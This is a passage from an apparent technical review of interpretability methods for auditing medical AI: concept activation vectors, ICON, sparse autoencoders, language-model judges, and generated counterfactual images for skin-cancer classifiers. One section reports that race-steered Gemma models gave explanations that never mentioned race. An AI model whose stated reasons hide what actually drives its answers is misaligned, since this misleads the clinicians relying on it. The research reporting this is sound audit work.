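Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the test, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They accept a concept only if a *t*-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect when the concept has no effect. A stricter version compares the concept's scores with the scores of CAVs trained only on random images, because those scores may not average 0.5 in a given model and layer.

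With so many runs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, so the difference from 0.5 is highly significant. The runs also vary only the random images. If the ruler photographs are brighter than the rest, they are brighter in all 500 runs, and the test cannot detect that the CAV partly represents brightness.

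In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because when many derivatives are close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV flips their signs. An auditor might then get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs reduces this instability.

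### Eyes, kidneys and heart traces

Kim and colleagues first checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see how much it depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When fifty people looked at heatmaps from the same kind of network, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

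The team then tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for a sign they don't use. For grade 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. This fitted a known error, as the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. This is a useful lead, but it rests on one doctor's reading, and nobody changed the model to see whether the errors went away.

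The list of signs also included scars from laser treatment. These scars are a sound basis for grading a treated patient but useless for finding severe disease in an untreated one. A high TCAV score would not distinguish between these two uses.

A concept may not appear in any single column of a hospital record. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted TCAV to a network that reads a patient's record hour by hour and predicts kidney injury within 48 hours. Each hour has up to 70,770 features, so a ranking of single features is hard to interpret. The team instead built concepts from stretches of patients' records and compared these with records from control patients matched on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and death in hospital.

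The researchers first tested kidney injury itself as a sanity check, and it raised the predicted risk at every point they examined. Treatment with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys, had only a small and unclear effect. Antibiotics, used as a stand-in for bacterial infection, did influence the predictions. But an antibiotic order also records a doctor's suspicion of infection, so this CAV cannot separate the infection from the doctor's response to it.

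An earlier kidney-injury model had been less accurate for women, so the team also tested the patient's sex, which their model did not receive as an input. SHAP could not have tested this because it divides a prediction only among the inputs. The classifier could not reliably tell women's activations from men's. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 59%, and guessing would give 50%. Mincu and colleagues caution that this does not rule out bias, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have missed the relevant changes.

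Electrocardiograms (ECGs) suit the method well because cardiologists have written precise rules for reading them, and software can find thousands of traces that satisfy each rule. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2024), Wagner, Mehari and colleagues tested three such rules. Under one of them, a QRS complex (the spike of each heartbeat) lasting more than 120 milliseconds suggests left bundle branch block, a blocked conduction pathway. They trained two types of network ten times each and fitted ten CAVs per network, which gave 100 scores for every combination of concept, layer and diagnosis. They counted a result only if the classifier was more than 70% accurate and the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25 and excluded 0.5.

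In both types of network, each rule consistently raised the score for its own diagnosis in every layer shown. This is the strongest of the three clinical studies because the result held across repeated training rather than just in one model.

Wagner and colleagues also tested two concepts that are not signs of disease. Being over 75 raised the scores for several heart conditions, in one or two layers, and being female raised the score for a normal ECG in both types of network. The team noted that normal ECGs are more common among the women in the dataset and concluded that the models use this relationship. But if the women's traces are more often normal than the randomly chosen comparison traces, the "female" CAV will point partly towards normal ECGs, and moving along it will raise the "normal" score even in a model that does not use sex. Matching the comparison patients on diagnosis would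 help to distinguish between these explanations.

More recent work is still mostly exploratory. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary chest X-ray study, found that CAVs for clinical concepts were stable across datasets, but its method of altering images along these vectors did not outperform the existing one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for microscope slides, describes TCAV as largely a research tool in that field.

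### Conditions for a trustworthy CAV

A TCAV score is only as good as the direction behind it. An auditor can check several conditions before interpreting one:

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| The layer encodes the concept | Measure the classifier's accuracy on new examples |
| The direction stands for this concept alone | Compare it with the CAVs of related and opposite concepts, and look at the images that lie furthest along it |
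| The concept's position does not matter | Map where in the image the CAV has its largest weights |
| The result does not depend on one layer or one set of random images | Repeat the test in several layers, with new random images |
| The test can give a negative result | Add an artefact that the model has never seen to the audit images, and test for it |

The method also assumes that a concept lies along a straight line in activation space, which is not true of some artefacts. Suppose "badly exposed X-ray" covers both images that are too dark and images that are too bright, and these lie on opposite sides of the normal images. No flat boundary can separate both kinds from the normal ones, so the classifier does little better than chance, even though the model may respond to either fault. Testing the two faults separately would solve this, if somebody recognises the problem. Other researchers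 have replaced the single direction with a curved region of activation space.

The other conditions also fail in practice. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise striped triangles, using artificial images of coloured shapes in which every red shape was a triangle. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it almost certainly did not require them to be red. The TCAV score for "red" was still high because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, which the team calls entanglement.

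A concept can also appear to raise a class's score in one layer and lower it in another. The team tested 16 concepts against six classes in a network trained on everyday photographs. In 14% of the combinations, at least a quarter of the layers with a significant result showed the opposite effect from the rest. The team proved that CAVs in two layers can have identical effects only if the network between them has a very unusual mathematical form, so we should expect some inconsistency between layers.

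A concept activation vector (CAV) can represent a concept in only one part of an image. When all the example images had stripes on the left, the CAV represented "stripes on the left". If an auditor tested for hospital tags using examples from a hospital that always puts its tag in the top left corner, the CAV would likewise represent only tags in that corner.

### A melanoma audit that looked reassuring

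Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a melanoma model with an AUC of 0.91. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible artefacts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 example images.

The classifiers for the clinical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the comparison images were random. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the team instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should be opposites, now resembled each other more than either resembled any other concept's CAV. This is probably because both classifiers used the same comparison images, so both CAVs partly represented the difference from those images.

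The team concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores showed no sign of the problem. Irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would hope, and many scores agreed across layers. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model reasons much as an expert does.

The classifiers for the artefacts were much more accurate, at 80% to 90%, but the results were still inconclusive. The ruler direction raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in a later one. The two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no reason to trust one over the other. There was weak evidence that the model used dark corners.

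### Replacing the classifier's direction

Part of the trouble comes from using a classifier to find the direction. A classifier looks for whatever best separates the two sets of images, which may not be the change that the concept causes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a simpler calculation called a pattern-based CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

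*v* = mean(*a* | concept present) − mean(*a* | concept absent)

A small invented model shows the difference. Let *r* be 1 if an image contains a ruler and 0 if not, and let *b* be the image's brightness. One layer has two activations, *a*₁ = *r* + *b* and *a*₂ = *b*, and the model's melanoma score is *a*₂. Adding a ruler changes only *a*₁, so the model does not rely on rulers.

A classifier can detect rulers perfectly by subtracting *a*₂ from *a*₁, which leaves *r*, so its direction is (1, −1). Moving in that direction lowers *a*₂ and therefore the melanoma score in every image, so the TCAV score is 0. This wrongly suggests that rulers always lower the melanoma score. If the images with and without rulers are equally bright on average, the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0), and the derivative of the melanoma score in that direction is correctly zero.

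Pahde and colleagues tested pattern-based CAVs on skin images to which they had added timestamps, hand X-rays whose brightness they had altered, and images of artificial birds. In all three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier-based CAVs in every layer. Each bird species differed from the others in only one body part, so an accurate network had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave the strongest possible TCAV result for all three networks tested, while classifier-based CAVs gave a weaker result for two. Classifiers are still better for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

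The pattern-based CAV can also mislead, as the invented model shows. If the ruler images are 0.2 brighter on average, the difference between the averages is (1.2, 0.2). Moving in that direction raises the melanoma score in every image, so the TCAV score rises to 1 even though the model still ignores rulers.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues found this problem in real networks in *ICON decomposition* (2026). They trained a skin-cancer model on images from which they had removed every black microscope circle, then audited it on images where they had added the circle to some of the melanomas. The scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high, even though the circle was correlated with melanoma only in the audit images and the model could not have learned to use it.

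The same happened with a timestamp that appeared in no training image. The team expressed each method's scores as shares of the total across nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal split would give each of the 18 about 5.6%. The timestamp's share was about 9% with pattern-based CAVs, but with classifier-based CAVs it ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of audit images.

Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the named concepts and the diagnosis together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and where several explain the same variation, it credits the one with the strongest link. What remains is the unexplained share:

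Σ (share for each concept and the diagnosis) + unexplained share = 1

In the last two layers of the clean model, ICON attributed less than 1% of the explained part of the output to the circle and less than 1% to the timestamp. In models that had learned the circle as a shortcut, the circle's share rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43%. These results favour testing concepts together. But ICON's rule for shared variation is a convention, and it could hide a shortcut that almost coincides with the diagnosis, as in the COVID-19 datasets where every positive image came from one source. Like CAVs, ICON also assumes linear relationships.

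Rane and colleagues also audited a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON showed that, of 30 concepts, sex explained the most of the model's output, and that the drinking label added almost nothing beyond it. When the team retrained the model on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. Ending an audit with such an experiment makes it much more convincing than reporting a score alone.

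### Choosing the examples

To get a TCAV score, auditors must choose example images, comparison images, a layer and a type of classifier. Mincu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a user might keep adjusting these choices until the expected concept appears. The melanoma audit shows how easily this could happen. Its first clinical CAVs were poor, but changing the comparison images made them more accurate and gave medically sensible scores. For the artefacts, adding flipped copies of the example images made more layers significant. Nicolson and colleagues had good reasons for both changes and reported the results before and after. An auditor who reported only the final version would make the results look more certain than they were.

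Testing many concepts increases the risk of false positives. An audit of 15 concepts in six layers requires 90 tests. If the model used none of the concepts, a threshold of *P* < 0.05 would still produce four or five false positives on average. Auditors can guard against this by choosing the examples, layers and thresholds before they see any scores, and by asking someone else to collect the examples.

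The choice of examples also determines whose version of a concept the CAV represents. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that examples drawn mostly from majority patients may give a less meaningful CAV for minority patients. Redness, for instance, looks different on pale and dark skin. A CAV built from images of pale skin could have high accuracy on new images of pale skin but be a poor guide to how the model treats other patients. This is an argument, not a measured result, but an auditor can test it by checking the classifier's accuracy separately for each group.

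### Shortcuts that nobody names

Even a perfect CAV tests only the concept an auditor chose, so a clean result on 20 concepts doesn't show whether the model uses any others. An auditor of the COVID-19 models described earlier might well have thought to test the left and right markers. Few would have collected X-rays in which the shoulders sit unusually high in the frame, although moving the shoulders had a large effect on those models.

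The variation in a model's output that ICON leaves unexplained is a partial warning that the list of concepts may be incomplete. Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Age explained about 77% of the variation in the model's output, and the 30 other concepts, which included scanner settings, explained less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so could come from a shortcut missing from the list or from nonlinear effects of age and the other concepts. ICON cannot distinguish between these explanations or help identify a missing concept. Finding one requires a method that generates its own candidate concepts, such as a sparse autoencoder.

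## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

Software can find candidate concepts by looking for recurring patterns in a model's activations. Unlike TCAV, this does not require anyone to supply examples of concepts such as rulers or hospital tags. But the concepts have no names, so somebody has to work out what each one represents and whether the model should use it.

### Dividing activations into parts

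Matrix factorisation is the simpler approach. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, cut patches from the images that a model assigns to one class and record the activations that each patch produces in one layer. This gives a table *A* with a row for each patch and a column for each neuron. The program then looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, which contain no negative numbers and minimise

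½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖²

Each column of *W* is a concept, a pattern of activity across the neurons. Each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one patch contains. With 1,000 patches, 512 neurons and ten concepts, the two tables replace 512,000 numbers with 15,120. This works only if the same patterns recur in many patches. Because neither table contains negative numbers, concepts cannot cancel each other out, so they tend to correspond to separate parts of an image.

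A reviewer identifies a concept by looking at the image patches where it is strongest. In a test on Waterbirds, a benchmark of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most land birds on land, the method reliably found a concept that was mainly background when it could use at least ten concepts per class. A list of about ten concepts could miss a tag that appears on 2% of X-rays, because giving the tag its own concept would barely reduce the total error.

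### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of features instead of ten. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use the basic design on images of prostate tissue. If *z* is the list of 768 activations for an image patch, the SAE computes

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*z* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*ẑ* = *W*_d *h* + *b*_d

The first line, the encoder, turns the 768 activations into 3,840 features, and ReLU sets any negative feature to zero. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

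‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + λ Σ *h*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so most features are zero for any given patch. Other designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest features. Either way, each feature has its own column in *W*_d, the direction it adds to the activations. An SAE therefore produces thousands of directions that an auditor can use much like concept activation vectors.

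Single neurons are hard to name because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a ruler produces the activations (1, 0), a hair (0, 1) and ink (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both rulers and ink, so neither name fits it. An SAE with three features can give each concept its own feature. It could also rebuild the ink activations from 0.7 of "ruler" and 0.7 of "hair", but the sparsity penalty would be 1.4λ, compared with λ for 1.0 of "ink", so the penalty favours the description that is easier to name.

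An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without finding meaningful features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on a trained network's activations from 909,873 CT and MRI images and, for comparison, on activations from a network with random weights. The best SAE for the random network reproduced 92% of the variation in its activations, compared with 94% for the trained network. But features from the random network identified anatomy with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, while the trained network's original activations reached 0.91.

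### From a feature to a finding

An audit with an SAE has five steps:

1. Train the SAE on the activations of one layer to get a list of features.
2. Measure how much each feature affects the model's output.
3. Collect the images or passages of text in which each feature is most active, and highlight where it is active.
4. Ask a clinician or a language model whether the highlighted content is a legitimate basis for the diagnosis.
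5. Intervene on the suspicious features and check whether the predictions change.

The second step is simple if the model's score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *w*. If *d*ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, removing the feature lowers the score by exactly

*h*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

When *w* · *d*ᵢ is zero, the model does not use the feature, however active it is. For features in earlier layers, the auditor has to run the rest of the network with and without the feature to see whether the output changes. A common and quicker substitute is to pick the features most strongly associated with the diagnosis, but only the with-and-without comparison can show whether the model relies on them.

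### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Fel and colleagues carried out most of this sequence on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Such a classifier would be least reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

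To make the shortcut as strong as possible, the team selected 1,152 training X-rays from the CheXpert dataset in which the drain predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Half show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half show neither. An existing chest X-ray network, RAD-DINO, turned each image into 768 numbers, and the team trained a linear classifier on these numbers. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy across these four groups.

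The SAE had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The team kept the 120 whose peak activation best separated the training X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged each feature from the five training X-rays that activated it most strongly, with the active patches highlighted. The team did not give the model any drain labels or tell it whether a feature was more common with or without pneumothorax.

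The team compared two sets of instructions for this judge. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube or line. This selected 24 features. In the second, they did not mention drains and asked for a score from 0 (genuine evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue), with 5 for ordinary anatomy. This selected 38 features with a score of at least 8, including 18 of the first 24. The judge gave a 9 to a feature it described as a drain crossing the chest. It also flagged features for ECG leads, text printed on the image and the black edge of the picture.

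To correct the classifier, the team sorted 600 X-rays by how active the selected features were in each image. Within each diagnosis, they compared the top 40% of images with the bottom 40%. These comparisons gave up to eight directions in RAD-DINO's activations. The team then retrained the classifier on the original 1,152 X-rays with a penalty for relying on those directions.

Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. Training the same classifier on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the diagnosis, raised it to 56.0%. With the penalty, several versions trained on the unbalanced data reached at least 56.0%, using either set of selected features. The selected directions also covered almost all (0.98 out of 1) of the direction the team calculated from true drain labels. These results are good evidence that the judge had found the drain and that the original classifier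 relied on it or something closely related.

This result is much weaker evidence that the correction can outperform balanced data. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even if the true accuracy were 56%, the classifier would do little better than guessing in its worst group. The penalty also covered several directions together, so the improvement does not show whether the classifier also used the ECG leads or the printed text.

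The procedure also needed more human help than its description as "autonomous" suggests. The team used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays and chose the penalty settings by worst-group accuracy on patients whose drain status they knew. A hospital that did not suspect drains could not take either step. The second set of instructions also defined genuine evidence of pneumothorax and listed medical devices and image borders among the possible spurious cues, so the judge had to recognise these things in the images but not work out which were medically valid.

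### A race feature in clinical language models

SAEs can also analyse models that read text. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied two small language models from 2024, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It used existing SAEs that described the middle layer of each model with about 16,000 features.

The researchers ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was recorded as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was active on the words "Black" and "African American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds,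 imprisonment and altercations with the police. A newer model, gpt-oss-20b, had a similar feature.

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether these associations affect the models' answers by steering the models, which means adding activity along a feature's direction while the model runs. They gave each model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. Turning up the race feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one.

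The models' own explanations did not reveal this effect, because none of them mentioned race. In one example, the steered model first gave the patient's race as African American, then answered "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

The size of the steering effect is harder to interpret. The feature responds to violence and imprisonment as well as race, so turning it up may have led the model to associate the patient with all three. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes" on 100 other summaries, which favours large effects. Steering shows that a model can respond to a feature, but not how much that feature affects its output on an ordinary note.

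Removing the feature is a better test of ordinary use, and here the results were mixed. In a simple task, the models invented a short description of a patient with a given condition. They made most of these patients Black. Removing the race feature reduced this more than an instruction to avoid stereotypes did:

| Condition | Black patients, unchanged model | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
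|---|---|---|---|
| Past cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The researchers then tested more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They ran each case twice, changing only the patient's stated race and, in the pain-relief cases, the name. Race affected the answers in all five comparisons. The largest effect was for uterine fibroids, where describing the patient as Black raised the log odds of "yes" by 0.51, multiplying the odds by about 1.7.

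This time, removing the race features had almost no effect. The researchers removed seven from the smaller model and nine from the larger one. The gap for fibroids fell by 0.05 and the gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03, while the other three did not change. Removing features from five layers instead of one did not improve the results. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons but overcorrected in the fifth.

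Ahsan and Wallace suggest that realistic notes spread information about race across many clinical features. That would explain why a model could still respond to race after every feature with a racial label was removed. An auditor who removed those features and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that race did not matter. Swapping the stated race in the notes was a more sensitive test than removing the features.

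### Scanner traces in tissue images

Pathology models may learn unwanted features because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology, although according to the review, this does not prove that the models rely on information about the centre to make predictions.

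Witte and colleagues tried to find the features responsible and remove them. They had images of 8,141 tissue samples from each of two scanners. After training the SAE, they trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the features and ranked the features by their weights in that classifier. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

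The gains were small and uneven. On images from the two scanners, the average AUC rose from 0.684 with the original activations to 0.696 with 256 features removed. Most of that gain came from using the SAE, since the AUC was already 0.693 with no features removed. On four sets of images prepared in ways the models had not seen, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features worked best. This raised the average AUC from 0.614 to 0.622, but lowered the AUC on one of the sets, thinly cut tissue, from 0.605 to 0.586.

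Part of the improvement may come from having a simpler classifier, since 91% of the features were removed. Some of the features that best identified the scanner responded to the empty background, but many responded to the same tissue in both versions of an image, only more strongly in one. Removing a feature that responds to tissue removes biological information along with information about the scanner.

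An experiment described in the same review suggests that a diagnosis may need little information about the hospital. Altering the activations of the pathology model UNI reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The small drop in the AUC for disease could reflect the loss of a shortcut or damage to a valid signal.

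### Ranking suspicious concepts automatically

Two methods from 2026 replace the human or AI judge with a calculation. Their developers tested both only on non-medical images.

Vitry and colleagues start from the model's mistakes. For each misclassified image, they move the activations *a* a step towards the correct answer:

*a*′ = *a* − *δ* ∇*L*

*L* measures the model's error on that image, and *δ* is the size of the step. They then check which concepts from the matrix factorisation this switches on or off. If the model missed a true case, the valid evidence was presumably there, so a concept that the step adds is likely to be a missing shortcut. If the model raised a false alarm, a concept that the step removes is likely to be a shortcut that misled it. A concept's bias score is the average of two shares:

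*S* = ½ (share of missed cases in which it switches on + share of false alarms in which it switches off)

Each share is net of changes in the opposite direction. Suppose a step towards "pneumothorax" switches on a drain concept in 30 of 40 missed cases, and the opposite step switches it off in 14 of 20 false alarms. The score is then ½ (0.75 + 0.70) = 0.725, above the team's threshold of 0.55.

On Waterbirds, concepts above the threshold consisted mostly of background. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and the known shortcut was gender. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, although they matched gender only weakly. One seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. The team points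 out that a method based on small patches works poorly for attributes spread across an image, which would include a scanner's overall brightness.

The method's central assumption would also be less reliable for clinical images. A model may miss a small pneumothorax because the valid sign is faint, not because a drain is absent. The step would then strengthen the valid concept, and the method could flag it as a bias. The method also needs mistakes to analyze, and the model may make very few if the audit images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

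The other method, which Chen, Li and Peng (2026) describe in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compares how strongly a concept influences a class with how often the two occur together. It uses a tool related to the SAE that learns how features in one layer affect those in later layers. The method flags a concept as spurious if it strongly influences the class but rarely appears with it. In a model trained on everyday photographs, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

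This rule could easily fail in medicine. Many patients with pneumothorax are treated with a drain, so a drain would have both strong influence and frequent co-occurrence. The method would classify it as a genuine cause, since the frequency of co-occurrence cannot distinguish a treatment from a symptom. The method would also flag a rare but valid sign of disease as spurious, because the sign would have strong influence but infrequent co-occurrence.

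### Features that split, merge or have the wrong name

An SAE is trained to describe activations economically, so its features may not match the concepts a clinician would choose. Suppose that a drain produces the activations (1, 0) and a collapsed lung (0, 1), and that they always appear together, giving (1, 1). Two separate features would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but one merged feature in the direction (0.7, 0.7) would incur only about 1.4λ. A reviewer could not call the merged feature either valid or spurious. Fel and colleagues applied their SAE to small patches of each X-ray, which probably helped, because a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung often lie in different patches.

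Conversely, one concept can split into many features. The first set of instructions in the pneumothorax experiment selected 24 tube features, some of which marked drains in different positions. An auditor who removed them one at a time could conclude that none mattered, so related features need testing together, as correlated features in patient records do.

A general feature can also stay inactive when a more specific one covers the same content, which researchers call absorption. For example, a "tube" feature might respond to every tube except those that have their own feature. Its encoder then does not reliably show what its decoder direction represents. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to define what a model should not rely on.

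Many features have no clear meaning. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes chest X-ray reports. A language model described nearly all of the SAE's 16,384 features, then used each description to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 descriptions, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The language model saw only text, so some of the unexplained features may represent visual content, including artefacts.

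Well-described features did not always behave as their descriptions suggested. When Bouzid and colleagues used such features to steer MAIRA-2, unintended changes to the reports were more common than intended ones. Even the best feature changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. In one report, steering with a feature described as the immediate notification of findings by telephone added a small pneumothorax and a second collection of fluid.

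Tests of feature names can also be too easy. Wesp and colleagues used one language model to describe 100 features from each of two networks, and another copy of it to pick the right description from five. It picked correctly for 70 features in one network and 83 in the other, compared with 20 expected from guessing. But the features tested were the 100 in each network that looked most consistent, and the wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features. A rough description such as "CT of the abdomen" could therefore be picked correctly even if the feature responded to something more specific. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the dataset excluded images of disease.

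A feature's name also depends on the examples used to generate it. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes but was labelled as vehicle maintenance, because the label came from general text. They generated new descriptions from clinical notes, which corrected many such errors. But the new description of the smaller model's race feature was only the term "African-American" ethnicity. It left out the feature's links to cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison, which the researchers found by reading the highlighted passages themselves.

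## Generated image pairs read by physicians

A heatmap may show that a skin-cancer model responds to a mole, but not which property of the mole matters. Dark pigment, several colours and an irregular pattern can occupy the same pixels, and the heatmap would highlight those pixels whichever property the model used. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, the computer scientist Su-In Lee says heatmaps are sufficient for many uses but suit dermatology poorly, because the signs of skin disease overlap and differ in texture and tone. Heatmaps also cannot highlight something missing from an image, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*.

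A counterfactual image is a generated variant of a real image, altered so that the model's output changes, and it can show which property of the image the model relies on. If a model classifies a mole as benign but a darker version of it as malignant, and nothing else differs, the model relies on the darkness. Researchers can make such edits by hand, as in the COVID-19 study that swapped the markers on X-rays, but only for features they already suspect. A generator trained against the model can produce the changes instead, and physicians can then describe them.

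### Training a generator against a fixed classifier

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

The classifier *f* stays fixed throughout. It gives each image *x* a score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant). The generator *G* receives an image and a target score *c*, and produces an altered image *G*(*x*, *c*). A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

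*L* = *L*_real + *L*_score + 3 *L*_same

*L*_real is low when the discriminator mistakes the generated image for a real one.

*L*_score measures how far the classifier's score for the new image is from the target. If the target is 0.95 and the classifier gives 0.60, this penalty is 0.33, and it falls to zero when the score reaches 0.95.

*L*_same keeps the new image close to the original:

*L*_same = ‖*x* − *G*(*x*, *f*(*x*))‖ + ‖*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *f*(*x*))‖

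The first term penalises any change when the target equals the image's existing score. The second penalises changes the generator cannot undo. The team lowered the weight on *L*_same from 100, the value used in earlier work, to 3 so that people could see the differences. The amount of change in the images therefore depends partly on the weight the researchers chose.

The team also corrected a fault in Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, the method they started from. Its discriminator compared generated "malignant" images with real images that the classifier scored as malignant. If those real images happened to show less hair, removing hair could help the generator fool the discriminator, even if the classifier ignored hair. The new discriminator compares generated images with all real images, which removes this incentive. The correction may still fail when two attributes almost always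 occur together, because the discriminator could easily recognise an image with only one of them as generated.

### The dermatology audit

The five classifiers came from research and from the consumer market:

- **DeepDerm** reproduces a well-known academic model that its developers had described as performing at the level of dermatologists.
- **ModelDerm 2018** is an academic model, a later version of which gained approval for use in Europe.
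- **Scanoma** and **Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD)** are smartphone apps.
- **SIIM-ISIC** is a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition. The winner combined 90 networks, and the team retrained three of them.

The developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models.

The team used only images of melanomas and harmless growths that resemble them. These included 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. The team trained a separate generator for each combination of classifier and image source, ten in all. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

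The audit then turned single images into a description of each classifier:

1. The generator made two versions of each original, one with a target score of 0.05 and one with 0.95. Comparing these with each other, instead of with the original, cancels out any flaw that the generator adds to every image.
2. The team discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. An original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. The final sample had 100 originals from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, which gives 960 pairs.
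3. The two dermatologists independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw. They did not know which image the classifier had called malignant, and pairs from different classifiers appeared in random order.
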